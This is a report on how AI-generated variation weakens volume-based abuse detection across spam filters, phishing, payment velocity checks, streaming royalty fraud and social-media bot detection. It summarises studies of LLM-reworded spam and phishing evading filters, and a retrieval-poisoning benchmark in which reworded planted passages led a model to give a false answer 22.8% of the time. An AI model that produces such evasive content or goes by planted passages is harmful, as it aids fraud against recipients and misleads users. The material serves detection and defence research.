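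MinHash also works on public comments. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on US regulations, uses it to group near-identical comments, so a campaign of 50,000 counts as one. In its data, 98.7% of the groups contain a single comment, but the 424 groups with at least 1,000 members account for 20.3% of all comments. If MinHash fails to match a campaign's comments, for instance because AI worded each one differently, the data overstate the number of separate opinions and understate the campaign's size.

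### Sending rates and word counts

Under a sending-rate limit, the provider counts how many messages an account, server or domain sends in an hour or a day, and slows or blocks the sender if the count gets too high. Rewording the messages doesn't change the count, but spammers can still evade the limit by splitting messages across many senders, and ordinary people's AI agents can still set off false alarms.

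Word-probability filters, often called Bayesian filters, use quantity less directly. They count how often each word has appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, give the formula for phishing, which is email that tries to trick people into revealing passwords or other information:

P(phishing | word) = P(word | phishing) × P(phishing) / P(word)

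Suppose half of all incoming mail is phishing, and the word "prize" appears in 10% of phishing emails and 0.5% of other emails. The word then appears in 5.25% of all mail, and the probability that an email containing it is phishing is 0.10 × 0.5 / 0.0525, or about 95%. A word equally common in both kinds of mail would leave the probability at 50%. Real filters combine the evidence from many words, usually treating them as independent. They work well as long as new spam resembles the spam people have already reported.

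| Method | What the filter counts | Effect of wording every message differently |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Identical copies received by many servers | Each message has a count of one |
| Near-duplicate detection | Messages that share most of their words or sequences | Most of the campaign looks unrelated |
| Sending-rate limits | Messages from one account, server or domain | None, unless the sender also splits the sending |
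| Word probabilities | Past spam and legitimate mail containing each word | Weaker evidence until the filter learns the new wording |

### The 2024 tests

The best-known figure on AI and spam filters comes from a study of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used program that combines word probabilities with many other tests. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reword old spam, at a cost of 0.17 cents an email, and found that up to 73.7% of the new versions got past the filter.

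That percentage is 101 of 137 emails, from a version of the experiment in which the researchers had removed most of the headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender and route. SpamAssassin relies heavily on headers, and without most of them it missed 91% of the spam before any rewording. The researchers reworded only the emails it had caught. When they kept the headers, changing only the date and anonymising addresses, 107 of 1,135 reworded emails (9.4%) got past the filter.

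In the experiment, rewriting whole sentences got many more emails past SpamAssassin than replacing suspicious words with milder ones from a fixed list, which GPT-4-Turbo had helped compile. Word replacement got at most 0.4% of the emails through. These results are good evidence that rewording defeats a filter that relies only on the text, but much weaker evidence that it defeats SpamAssassin in normal use, partly because the emails were almost 20 years old and the program had its default settings.

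Afane and colleagues tested commercial filters too. They took 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones from an older collection. They had GPT-4o reword the phishing emails in two ways, the second guided by examples, and recorded how many reached the inbox.

| Filter | Original phishing missed, of 600 | First rewording | Second rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
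| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |

Gmail's filter missed 1.8% of the originals and 19.5% after the second rewording. The study's printed detection rates differ slightly, apparently because its table swaps the counts of correctly identified phishing and legitimate emails. The filter still caught four in five reworded emails, but about ten times as many got through. That is a big gain for a large campaign, since the sender pays almost nothing for the emails that fail.

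Afane and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by training three simple word-based classifiers on a collection that included AI-reworded phishing. The classifiers' accuracy on such emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, and the best reached 94.4%. This suggests that word-based filters can be trained to detect a particular style of rewording, but they need new examples if a sender switches to another model or style.

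A later comparison supports that concern. For *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran ten detectors on several public collections. Nine of the detectors, including SpamAssassin, did worse on AI-written than on human-written material. The detector that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on AI-written material, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The collections differed in other ways too, so AI authorship may not explain the whole drop. In a more controlled test, the researchers compared three rewordings of the same 1,600 phishing messages and found significant differences in how many the detectors caught. Changing only the AI model that generated the phishing also changed the results for every detector they examined.

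Filters can also use language models. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites several studies in which general-purpose models matched or outperformed older detectors trained for the task. Such a model can recognise a request for a password in wording it has never seen. But this method relies on the content of a single message, not on how many were sent.

### AI-written spam in real mail

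Laboratory tests show what spammers could do with AI, but not how often they do it. The best evidence on actual use comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda. They analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. The data ran from February 2022 to April 2025, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

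Nobody can be certain whether AI wrote a particular email. The researchers therefore assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release, and used them to measure how often a detector wrongly labelled human writing as AI. They estimated, using the most precise of three detection methods, that AI had generated at least about 51% of the spam by April 2025. The figure was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager, colleague or supplier to obtain money or information. All three methods showed steady growth after ChatGPT's release.

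The researchers also found signs that attackers were using AI to polish their writing and to produce multiple versions of the same message. These could help a sender evade filters that count matching checksums, or learn which wording gets the most replies. The study doesn't establish which purpose mattered more.

Headlines applied the result to all spam, as in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), but the sample contained only emails that one company, Barracuda, had caught. If AI-written spam is harder to catch, its true share could be higher than 51%, though other companies' customers may receive a different mix. The study also can't measure how much spam gets past filters, but it shows that Barracuda was still catching large amounts of AI-written spam. According to Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Asaf Cidon, one of the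 researchers, was not worried about AI-generated spam as long as it remains text-based.

### Personal emails in bulk

Before generative AI, bulk mail was usually generic and personal mail usually came in small numbers, so a filter or a reader could use one feature to predict the other. The largest test of what happens when AI breaks this link is a field experiment presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. The employees knew that a test was coming, but not when.

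Software ran a web search on the email address of each of 3,310 people, summarised what it found and wrote each person a tailored message. A researcher personalised messages by hand for another 100 people, and the rest got a generic email written by a person or an AI model.

| Type of email | Recipients | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
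| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%, so personalisation by AI appears to have multiplied the click rate by more than two and a half. Part of that difference may be due to who received the emails. Only people with information about them online could get a personalised email, and most recipients of generic emails had none. In small control groups of people with such information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%. Personalisation probably still helped, but less than it first appears.

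Generating personalised emails for 4,010 people cost about $120, or $0.03 each, which at a 10% click rate comes to about $0.30 a click. The researcher who wrote emails by hand spent seven minutes on each, so writing 3,310 of them would have taken more than 380 hours. The hand-written emails were more effective, but a criminal would need a large staff to send that many.

The university had told its spam filter to let the emails through, so the click rates do not show whether they would have reached anyone in a real attack. When the researchers tested the emails against the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. However, they had used a limited set of invented senders, and they noted that the sender names would have reliably identified the campaign. Because the texts differed, comparing them could not have revealed the campaign, but counting repeated names could have. A more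 careful attacker would have varied the names, but domains and servers to send from are in shorter supply than believable names.

### Matching by meaning

If rewording gets spam past a filter that compares words, the filter can compare meanings instead. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. This method works across different wordings and even languages, but it also flags messages from honest people who happen to write about the same thing.

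Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured this trade-off in a system where an AI model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection. They planted groups of six passages supporting a false answer. In some groups the passages were nearly identical, and in others each was worded differently.

| Filter | Threshold | Near-identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
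|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The contrast between 100% and 0% comes partly from the study's design, because Lee and Kim discarded groups whose passages overlapped too much. They also tested passages of about 100 words in a reference collection, not emails. Still, an ordinary language model easily produced enough variation to evade the word-overlap filter completely.

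The 1.8% false-alarm rate applies to pairs, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms in a large batch. If 100 customers write to an energy company about the same power cut, their letters form 4,950 pairs. At the experiment's rate, a threshold of 0.95 would flag about 89 of them. A filter that joins flagged pairs into groups could mistake dozens of strangers for one campaign. The risk grows if many of the customers used the same AI assistant to draft their letters.

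Reworded copies can also be more persuasive than near-identical ones. Lee and Kim gave an AI model the six planted passages, two that supported the correct answer, and two others. The model gave the planted answer 4.0% of the time when the six passages were near-identical and 22.8% when they were reworded. It apparently treated differently worded passages more like independent sources, the error that count inflation depends on.

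A study of Telegram, a messaging service with public channels, suggests that matching by meaning works less well in a noisier setting. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted AI-written campaigns into 1.07 million real messages from 195 channels covering conflicts in the Middle East. Detectors based on identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, dropped its links or staggered its posts. Matching by meaning found the campaigns that posted heavily, including multilingual ones, but missed those that posted little. It also wrongly flagged some political perspectives more than others.

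### What rewording leaves unchanged

Versions that look different may still have parts in common. The clearest example comes from a study of malicious software. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial AI model, generate 200 versions of a program that collects, encrypts and transmits files. In half of the runs, they told the model to make each version different from the earlier ones. The versions varied so much that a standard clustering method could not sort most of them into stable families.

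Older signature matching, which searches for a fixed sequence of code, still worked. Every version had separate parts, and the model never changed the commands and names that connected them. One signature identified every version of two of the four parts, and no part needed more than three. These are best-case results because the researchers chose the signatures after seeing all the samples. They also warn that a program with a different structure might lack these fixed connections, so the advantage may not last.

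Phishing campaigns have a similar weakness, because a message usually has to come from a server and send the victim somewhere. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports data from Cofense, a company that sells phishing protection. In 2025, 76% of the web addresses that started an infection appeared only once across its customers, so a blocklist of exact addresses would have been nearly useless against them. But 94% of those single-use addresses relied on infrastructure that Cofense had seen before. A filter that counts messages by the server or domain behind each link can still detect campaigns whose texts and links are all different.

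That approach is less useful for the 18% of malicious emails that Cofense classed as conversational. These ask the recipient to reply or carry out a routine task such as a payment, and typically contain no link or attachment. The main technical evidence is then the sender's address, and even that looks normal if an attacker has taken over a real employee's account. Volume was never a strong sign of this kind of fraud, since the attacker may need only one successful request to an accounts department.

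### Who sent the message

Counting messages by sender requires some certainty about who the sender is, because email's original design lets anyone type any address in the "From" line. Three standards deal with this:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
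- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to each message. The receiving server verifies it with a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the visible "From" address. It also lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

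Without DMARC, a fraudster could pass SPF and DKIM with their own domain while showing the bank's address to the reader. None of the three standards shows that a sender is honest, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate every message correctly. But authentication lets a mail provider keep a reliable record of each domain's behaviour, including how much it sends and how often recipients complain. However easily AI can write new messages, a spammer who ruins a domain's reputation has to start again with another, which usually costs money to register and has no record to help its messages reach the inbox.

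The large email providers now apply stricter authentication rules to bulk senders. Since February 2024, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to use SPF or DKIM, but bulk senders must use both, along with DMARC, and include a one-click way to unsubscribe in marketing messages. *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*, a compliance checklist, reports that Yahoo introduced matching rules at the same time and that Microsoft followed with similar ones in May 2025.

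Google has become stricter about enforcing its email requirements. An earlier version of its advice described slowing down bulk mail from domains without a DMARC record. Since November 2025, Google has been increasing temporary and permanent rejections of messages that do not meet the requirements.

AI weakens the 5,000-message limit much less than other volume signals because Google does not treat crossing it as a sign of bad intent. The limit is fifty times the 100-a-day threshold in the American criminal statute on deceptive email, and senders who cross it must meet a set of technical requirements. An honest shop that crosses it has to do some work to set up authentication, but it can keep sending newsletters, and nobody has to decide whether it is a spammer.

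Google relies more on complaints to separate wanted from unwanted bulk mail. Each day it calculates the share of a sender's messages that users report as spam, and it advises senders to keep that rate below 0.1%. Suped's *how does google postmaster compliance work*, a page from an email-services company, explains that higher rates hurt a bulk sender's delivery. Above 0.3%, a sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days. For 10,000 messages that reach inboxes, these two rates equal 10 and 30 complaints.

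Rewording messages does not by itself lower the user-reported spam rate, since people can report an unwanted message whatever its wording. A sender can split mail among many domains to keep each one below 5,000 messages a day, but every domain still needs SPF or DKIM, and Google applies the spam rate to small senders too. The rate is less informative for small senders because a single report against a domain that sends 50 messages puts its rate at 2%. One annoyed recipient can therefore make an honest sender look worse than a professional spammer.

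Complaints also depend on recipients recognising what they have received. A convincing personalised email may draw few complaints until the victims have lost money. Someone who wants to harm a competitor could also subscribe to its newsletter from several dozen accounts and report every issue as spam. With 10,000 subscribers, 30 false complaints would reach 0.3%. The reliability of the complaint rate therefore depends on how well Google checks who controls the accounts that complain.

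## Fraud checks based on speed and quantity

Banks, shops and online services use rules called velocity checks to limit how fast a customer can act. A check responds when too many of the same action come from one card, device, account or address in a short period. A typical target is a thief who has bought 500 stolen card numbers and makes a small purchase with each to find out which still work. Honest shoppers rarely try more than two or three cards.

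### How a velocity check works

Suppose an online shop counts attempts to pay over the last ten minutes. Each time someone tries to pay, its software goes through four steps:

1. It reads the card number, the device, the customer's account, the internet address and the delivery address.
2. For each of these, it adds the new attempt to a running count and drops any attempt more than ten minutes old.
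3. It compares each count with a limit, which may be lower for a card than for an internet address that a whole office shares.
4. If every count is within its limit, the payment goes ahead. Otherwise the software refuses it, asks for further proof, such as a code from the customer's phone, or holds the order for an employee to review.

The thief uses each card once, so the count per card never exceeds one, but the count per device reaches 500. The thief can stay within a limit of five per device by using five cards on each of 100 devices. The thief can also spread the attempts over time, since five every ten minutes add up to 720 a day, so the shop also needs a daily limit. The American statute on deceptive email similarly has daily, monthly and yearly limits.

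Choosing the limit means weighing missed fraud against blocked customers. In an invented example, 100,000 devices reach the shop's checkout in a month, and thieves control 500 of them. The shop loses $200 for each thief's device it misses and $20 for each customer it turns away.

| Attempts allowed in ten minutes | Thieves' devices blocked, of 500 | Customers blocked, of 99,500 | Thieves' share of blocked devices | Total cost to the shop |
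|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 450 | 1,990 | 18% | $49,800 |
| 5 | 350 | 199 | 64% | $33,980 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 91% | $60,400 |

Without any check the shop would lose $100,000. Blocks are most often correct under the limit of ten, but that limit costs the shop more than the limit of five because it misses 300 devices used by thieves.

### Michael Smith's songs

Music streaming services have a similar problem with fake plays. Spotify, Apple Music and several others divide a pool of royalties in proportion to plays, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. An artist with 1% of the plays gets 1% of the money, so fake plays take income from other artists. Services therefore look for songs whose plays seem unnatural.

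Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, avoided this kind of check by acquiring more songs. The US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, filed in New York, quotes an email he sent himself in October 2017. He had 52 accounts with cloud services, each running 20 automated listener accounts, or 1,040 listeners in all. Each listener could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays in total. At half a cent a play, he expected $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

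Smith's own catalogue was too small for this. If he had only 100 songs, each would have had more than 6,600 plays a day. He later complained to a partner that if "we get too many streams on one song it comes down". In 2018 the head of an AI music company began supplying him with songs, soon thousands a week and eventually hundreds of thousands in total. Smith gave them randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and invented artists, such as "Calm Baseball".

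In one month of 2023, his accounts generated 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). The table divides that total among catalogues of different sizes. The last row uses the smallest catalogue size that fits the indictment's "hundreds of thousands".

| Songs sharing the plays | Plays per song that month | Plays per song per day |
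|---|---|---|
| 100 | 809,000 | about 27,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,090 | about 270 |
| 200,000 | about 405 | about 13 |

Smith also used several streaming services, so each would have recorded only part of those 13 daily plays. A billion plays of 50,000 songs is 20,000 per song, not the "a couple of times" that the indictment gives for a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs. But 20,000 plays over several years is still unremarkable. By February 2024 Smith was claiming over 4 billion plays since 2019, which for 200,000 songs is about 11 a day each.

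Adding songs did not lower the number of plays per account. An account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. Even if Smith divided the 2023 plays among 10,000 accounts, which was the most he had at any time, each would have averaged about 270 plays a day, or roughly ten hours of listening at the same pace. To hide this, he registered accounts under false names and disguised their internet connections so that they did not all appear to be in his house.

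The disguise did not always work. In March 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers musicians' work to streaming services, questioned one of his songs. That October it told him that several services had reported him for streaming abuse. He denied everything and continued. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that pays certain American royalties to songwriters, stopped paying him. One of his representatives then told the collective how he could compose and record so quickly, and said that no computer had generated the works. This suggests that the size of his catalogue, which had kept each song inconspicuous, had itself become suspicious.

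Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October 2026, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Smith also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to The Music Network.

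### Most AI songs have few plays

Anyone can now get songs the way Smith did, but without a partner in the business. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) estimate that 6,000 songs cost about $126 a year, including distribution, or roughly two cents each. They examined 40.7 million songs released on Spotify since January 2024 to find out what happens to such music. They identified the AI-generated songs using labels that Deezer, a French streaming service, had given the same songs.

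AI songs made up less than 1% of weekly releases in January 2024 and more than 40% by early November 2025. Spotify pays royalties on a song only if it reaches 1,000 plays within 12 months. Of the AI songs, 93% had fewer than 1,000 plays, compared with 64% of human-made songs. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, so a low play count is weak evidence that AI made a song, and even weaker evidence that its owner is dishonest. The gap is not only because AI songs are newer. When the researchers followed a fixed set of songs from January to May 2026, 92.7% of the AI songs and 67.5% of the others had fewer than 1,000 plays in that period.

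The study also used volume as a signal, classing anyone who released at least 30 AI songs a month as a producer of "slop", meaning low-effort material made in bulk. Only 2.7% of AI musicians met this definition, but by October 2025 they were releasing more songs than all the others combined. Since the definition is based on output, the study cannot show that high output indicates low effort or bad intent. It found that the number of songs released was not strongly related to income, and some of the highest earners in the group released only 30 to 50 songs a month. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of these high earners used bots, but they had no direct evidence.

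Uploading a large number of songs can also make money without fake plays. By the study's estimate, a song with 6,000 plays a month earns about $200 a year, more than the $126 it costs to release 6,000 songs. Someone might upload thousands in the hope that one succeeds, even though most of these high-volume musicians earned nothing. An honest musician can therefore have as large a catalogue as a fraudster.

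Few distributors, the companies that deliver musicians' songs to streaming services, stop either group. The researchers generated 88 songs and submitted eight to each of 11 distributors, at most two a day per distributor to avoid triggering limits on frequent uploads. Nine distributors approved all eight, including four of the five whose policies prohibited AI music at the time. The other two rejected 15 of their 16 songs but did not identify any as AI-generated. Streaming services then accepted nearly all of the 73 approved songs.

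Software can recognise unaltered AI music well. An open version of Deezer's method was 99.6% accurate on 1,000 AI songs and 1,000 human ones. But Deezer's own detector missed all 20 AI songs that researchers had altered by compressing them, shifting their pitch, adding reverb or passing them through another AI model. Training the open version on altered songs restored its accuracy to about 95% on songs altered in those four ways, though not necessarily on songs altered in new ways. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a test of several detectors, also found that alterations and human contributions to a song substantially affect the results.

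Deezer told Wu and colleagues that it had seen little sign of users trying to fool its detector, so the labels in their study are probably mostly right. The study does not include the more than 75 million spam tracks that Spotify says it has removed, so it probably understates how much AI music people have uploaded.

### Fraudulent plays on Deezer

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on fraud, but it sells its AI music detector and so benefits if the problem looks serious. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), it receives nearly 90,000 AI songs a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days in June 2026. These songs account for only 1% to 3% of plays. In 2025, up to 85% of plays of AI songs were fraudulent, compared with 8% for the whole catalogue. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives the same shares in October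 and a total of more than 42 million AI songs detected by the end of August.

The 85% figure partly reflects Deezer's own policy. Deezer leaves AI songs out of its recommendations, so they have fewer genuine listeners and fake plays make up a larger share of their total plays. The figure might be much lower on a service that recommends them. Some people do listen to AI music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated song in their playlists.

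Most fake plays also appear to be of music not made by AI. If AI songs had 3% of Deezer's plays in 2025 and 85% of those were fraudulent, fake plays of AI songs made up about 2.6% of all plays. Fake plays of all songs made up 8%, so at least two-thirds of them were of songs that Deezer had not labelled as AI-generated. A ban on AI music, such as the one The Next Web (2026) reports at the music site Bandcamp, would not stop that fraud.

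### What fake listeners cost

A song earns its owner nothing until a listener's account plays it and a service pays. Smith's expenses show that these steps are much harder than generating songs. At the study's price, generating and distributing 200,000 songs would now cost about $4,200. Between 2020 and 2023, Smith moved $1.3 million into debit cards to pay for his listener accounts and otherwise support the scheme. He also paid people in the United States and abroad to enter the registration details, though an AI agent could probably do much of that work today.

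The movement of money was better evidence of Smith's intent than the number of songs. He transferred some of his royalties through a company account to debit cards in dozens of false names, then used those cards to pay for the accounts that played his songs. An honest musician with 200,000 songs has no reason to buy subscriptions for invented listeners. But a streaming service may see only some of these payments, and prosecutors needed bank records and emails to show them all.

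The price of an account also limits how thinly a fraudster can spread plays. If each play earns half a cent, an account that costs $10 a month needs 2,000 plays to cover its cost, or about 67 a day, which is heavy but possible listening for a real person. If a family subscription lowers the price to $3 an account, 20 plays a day are enough, and nobody could identify the account from its play count alone. These prices are invented, but Smith used family plans because they were the cheapest way to buy accounts in bulk.

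Minimum-play rules limit how many songs a fraudster can spread plays across. Spotify pays nothing for a song with fewer than 1,000 plays a year, so a fraudster who can generate a million plays a year can earn money from at most 1,000 songs. The rule is less of an obstacle to a large operation. If a quarter of Smith's plays had been on Spotify, his 2023 rate would have kept about 240,000 songs above the minimum. The rule also denies payment to the many honest musicians among the 64%.

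Deezer doesn't pay royalties on plays it considers fraudulent. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI songs that people use for streaming fraud and AI songs that nobody has played for at least six months. Deleting unplayed songs hardly affects someone like Smith, whose bots played everything. Deleting songs used for fraud carries a risk of count inflation, since a rival could send bots to an AI musician's songs to have them removed. Musicians may also hire a promoter without knowing that it uses bots, as Smith falsely suggested he had. Withholding payment for the fake plays harms an innocent musician much less than deleting the song does, and still prevents a fraudster from profiting.

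### Shopping agents that look like thieves

Velocity checks can also wrongly flag a real customer as a criminal when an AI agent does the shopping. An agent may open 50 product pages in a few seconds and try the checkout repeatedly with different discount codes or delivery options. If its provider runs thousands of customers' agents from one data centre, the shop sees thousands of accounts and cards behind a few internet addresses. Smith's accounts had a similar pattern until he disguised their connections.

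In the invented shop, a limit of five attempts blocked 350 thieves' devices and 199 customers. If another 2% of customers started using agents that exceed the limit, it would block about 2,190 customers, and thieves' share of blocked devices would fall from 64% to 14%. The limit prevents $70,000 of fraud, so if each blocked customer costs the shop $20, the limit is worth keeping only while it blocks fewer than 3,500 customers. It would block that many if a little over 3% of customers used such agents.

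No payment network or large retailer appears to have published what share of genuine agent purchases its fraud checks refuse. The public evidence is mostly about businesses that exclude agents altogether. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some retailers accept agents but others, including Amazon, have blocked them. Royal Bank of Canada has barred customers' own agents from its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) quotes an American Express notice telling customers that an agent using their login details "may no longer be able to connect".

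These bans do not show that speed-based checks were failing. Six large banks warned about shopping agents in September 2026 because of fraud, privacy and payment risks, according to *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) reports that one of their fears was that agents could expose card details, which can happen in a single slow purchase. Some businesses may also have commercial motives. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, now blocks agents by default on pages that carry advertising, where agents are of little use to advertisers, according to *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (PYMNTS, 2026).

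A ban on shopping agents is a cruder fraud check than a velocity check. It wrongly blocks every honest customer whose agent the shop recognises, and it may miss a criminal whose program looks like a person using a browser. Smith's bots, for example, played music through the streaming services' ordinary web players.

A shop that wants to admit agents can count attempts per card and per customer, since an agent usually pays with its own customer's card. Standards for how agents identify themselves and their users would make these counts easier to keep. Page views and attempts per internet address are poor measures when many customers' agents share a data centre. The shop can also track declined payments. Suppose an agent provider and a thief each send 5,000 orders an hour, every one with a different card. If banks decline 3% of the provider's payments and 90% of the thief's, the shop can tell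 them apart within a few dozen orders. But a thief who buys only cards that someone else has already tested would have few declines, and the shop might not learn of the fraud until cardholders dispute the charges weeks later.

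## Platform rules on posting rates and coordinated accounts

Researchers have classified social media accounts as bots, meaning accounts run by software, when they post faster than a set rate. This method misses campaigns that spread their posts over many accounts, so platforms also look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while hiding that they do. The usual evidence is that the accounts behave too much alike, but AI can make them behave differently.

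### Fifty posts a day

The best-known posting threshold comes from *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016), which examined 18.9 million tweets with hashtags about the 2016 American presidential election. The tweets came from 3.7 million accounts over nine days. The study classed accounts as highly automated if they averaged at least 50 of these tweets a day. Only 4,160 accounts met that threshold, but they produced 17.9% of the tweets, or about 90 a day each. The average account posted one of these tweets every two days.

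Kollanyi and colleagues acknowledged that the limit of 50 tweets a day could misclassify both people and bots. A very active person could reach it, especially by reposting other people's tweets, and a bot could post almost nothing until its owner needed it.

Kreil (2019), a data journalist, applied the limit to 306,954 accounts whose owners had proved their identity to Twitter. Over nine days, 4,475 of them (1.46%) reached it, and these accounts wrote 30.7% of the group's tweets. The author Cory Doctorow averaged 142 tweets a day, and one member of the German parliament posted up to 300. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Kreil counted all tweets and the original rule counted only those about the election. Some of the 4,475 accounts may also have belonged to news organisations that use software to post their headlines. Calling those accounts automated would be correct but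 would not show whether they deceived anyone.

Researchers disagreed on how many tweets a day should count as suspicious. According to *Spotting bots, cyborgs and inauthentic activity*, a guide for journalists, the Atlantic Council's research lab treated 72 a day as suspicious and more than 144 as highly suspicious. *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (2018) called a fixed limit arbitrary and calculated limits from its own sample instead. One statistical method gave 54 tweets a day and another gave 165. The second method flagged the most active 5% of users, so it would have flagged 5% even if the sample had contained no bots.

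High posting rates were still a sensible place to start. First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing* explains that splitting a campaign among many accounts was "much more expensive" than posting a lot from a few. Someone had to write for every account and keep its character consistent. AI can now do that work, but the campaign still has to obtain the accounts.

Combining the posting rate with other features did not solve the problem. Botometer, the most widely used bot detector in academic research, scored Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that in April 2018 Botometer classed 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later that figure was 0.4%, possibly because its developers had added those accounts to its training data, but it still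 misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates as bots. It also classed 60.7% of the known bots in one public collection as human. If the 12% and 60.7% error rates held on a network where 15% of accounts were bots, only about 37% of flagged accounts would be bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil also criticise how researchers used the scores to estimate what share of accounts were bots. Choosing a threshold requires an assumption about how common bots are, which is what the studies were trying to find out. Among followers of German political parties, one threshold produced a bot share of 51.8% and a lower one produced 67%. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of flagged accounts from several studies by hand and found no bots posing as people to manipulate opinion.

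### Accounts that act too much alike

A group of accounts can look suspicious even if each member looks normal. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for finding such groups. It assumes that authentic users are "somewhat independent of each other", so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. A common version has five steps:

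1. For each account, count how often it shared each link, used each hashtag or posted in each short period.
2. Multiply each count by a weight that is higher for rare items. A usual weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item.
3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of accounts. Cosine similarity, a common choice, is 1 if two accounts have the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.
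4. Keep only the strongest ties, such as the top 1%.
5. Find the groups of accounts that are still connected, and have a person inspect them.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing an election. Half of them use the hashtag #vote, which gets a weight of ln(1 + 1,000/500), or 1.1. Only four share a certain link, which gets a weight of ln(1 + 1,000/4), or 5.5. Account A uses the hashtag three times and shares the link twice. Account B uses the hashtag once and shares the same link twice. Account C uses the hashtag three times and shares a different, equally rare link twice.

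| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| A and C | 0.69 | 0.08 |

Without weights, A and C look fairly similar because they both use a popular hashtag. With weights, only A and B do.

The method can use almost anything that accounts have in common. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 Twitter accounts that had taken the same username, one after another, within five days. Another group of six accounts shared seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and was apparently raising money from both sides. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) applied a similar method and found a cluster of accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags.

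### When similarity is a coincidence

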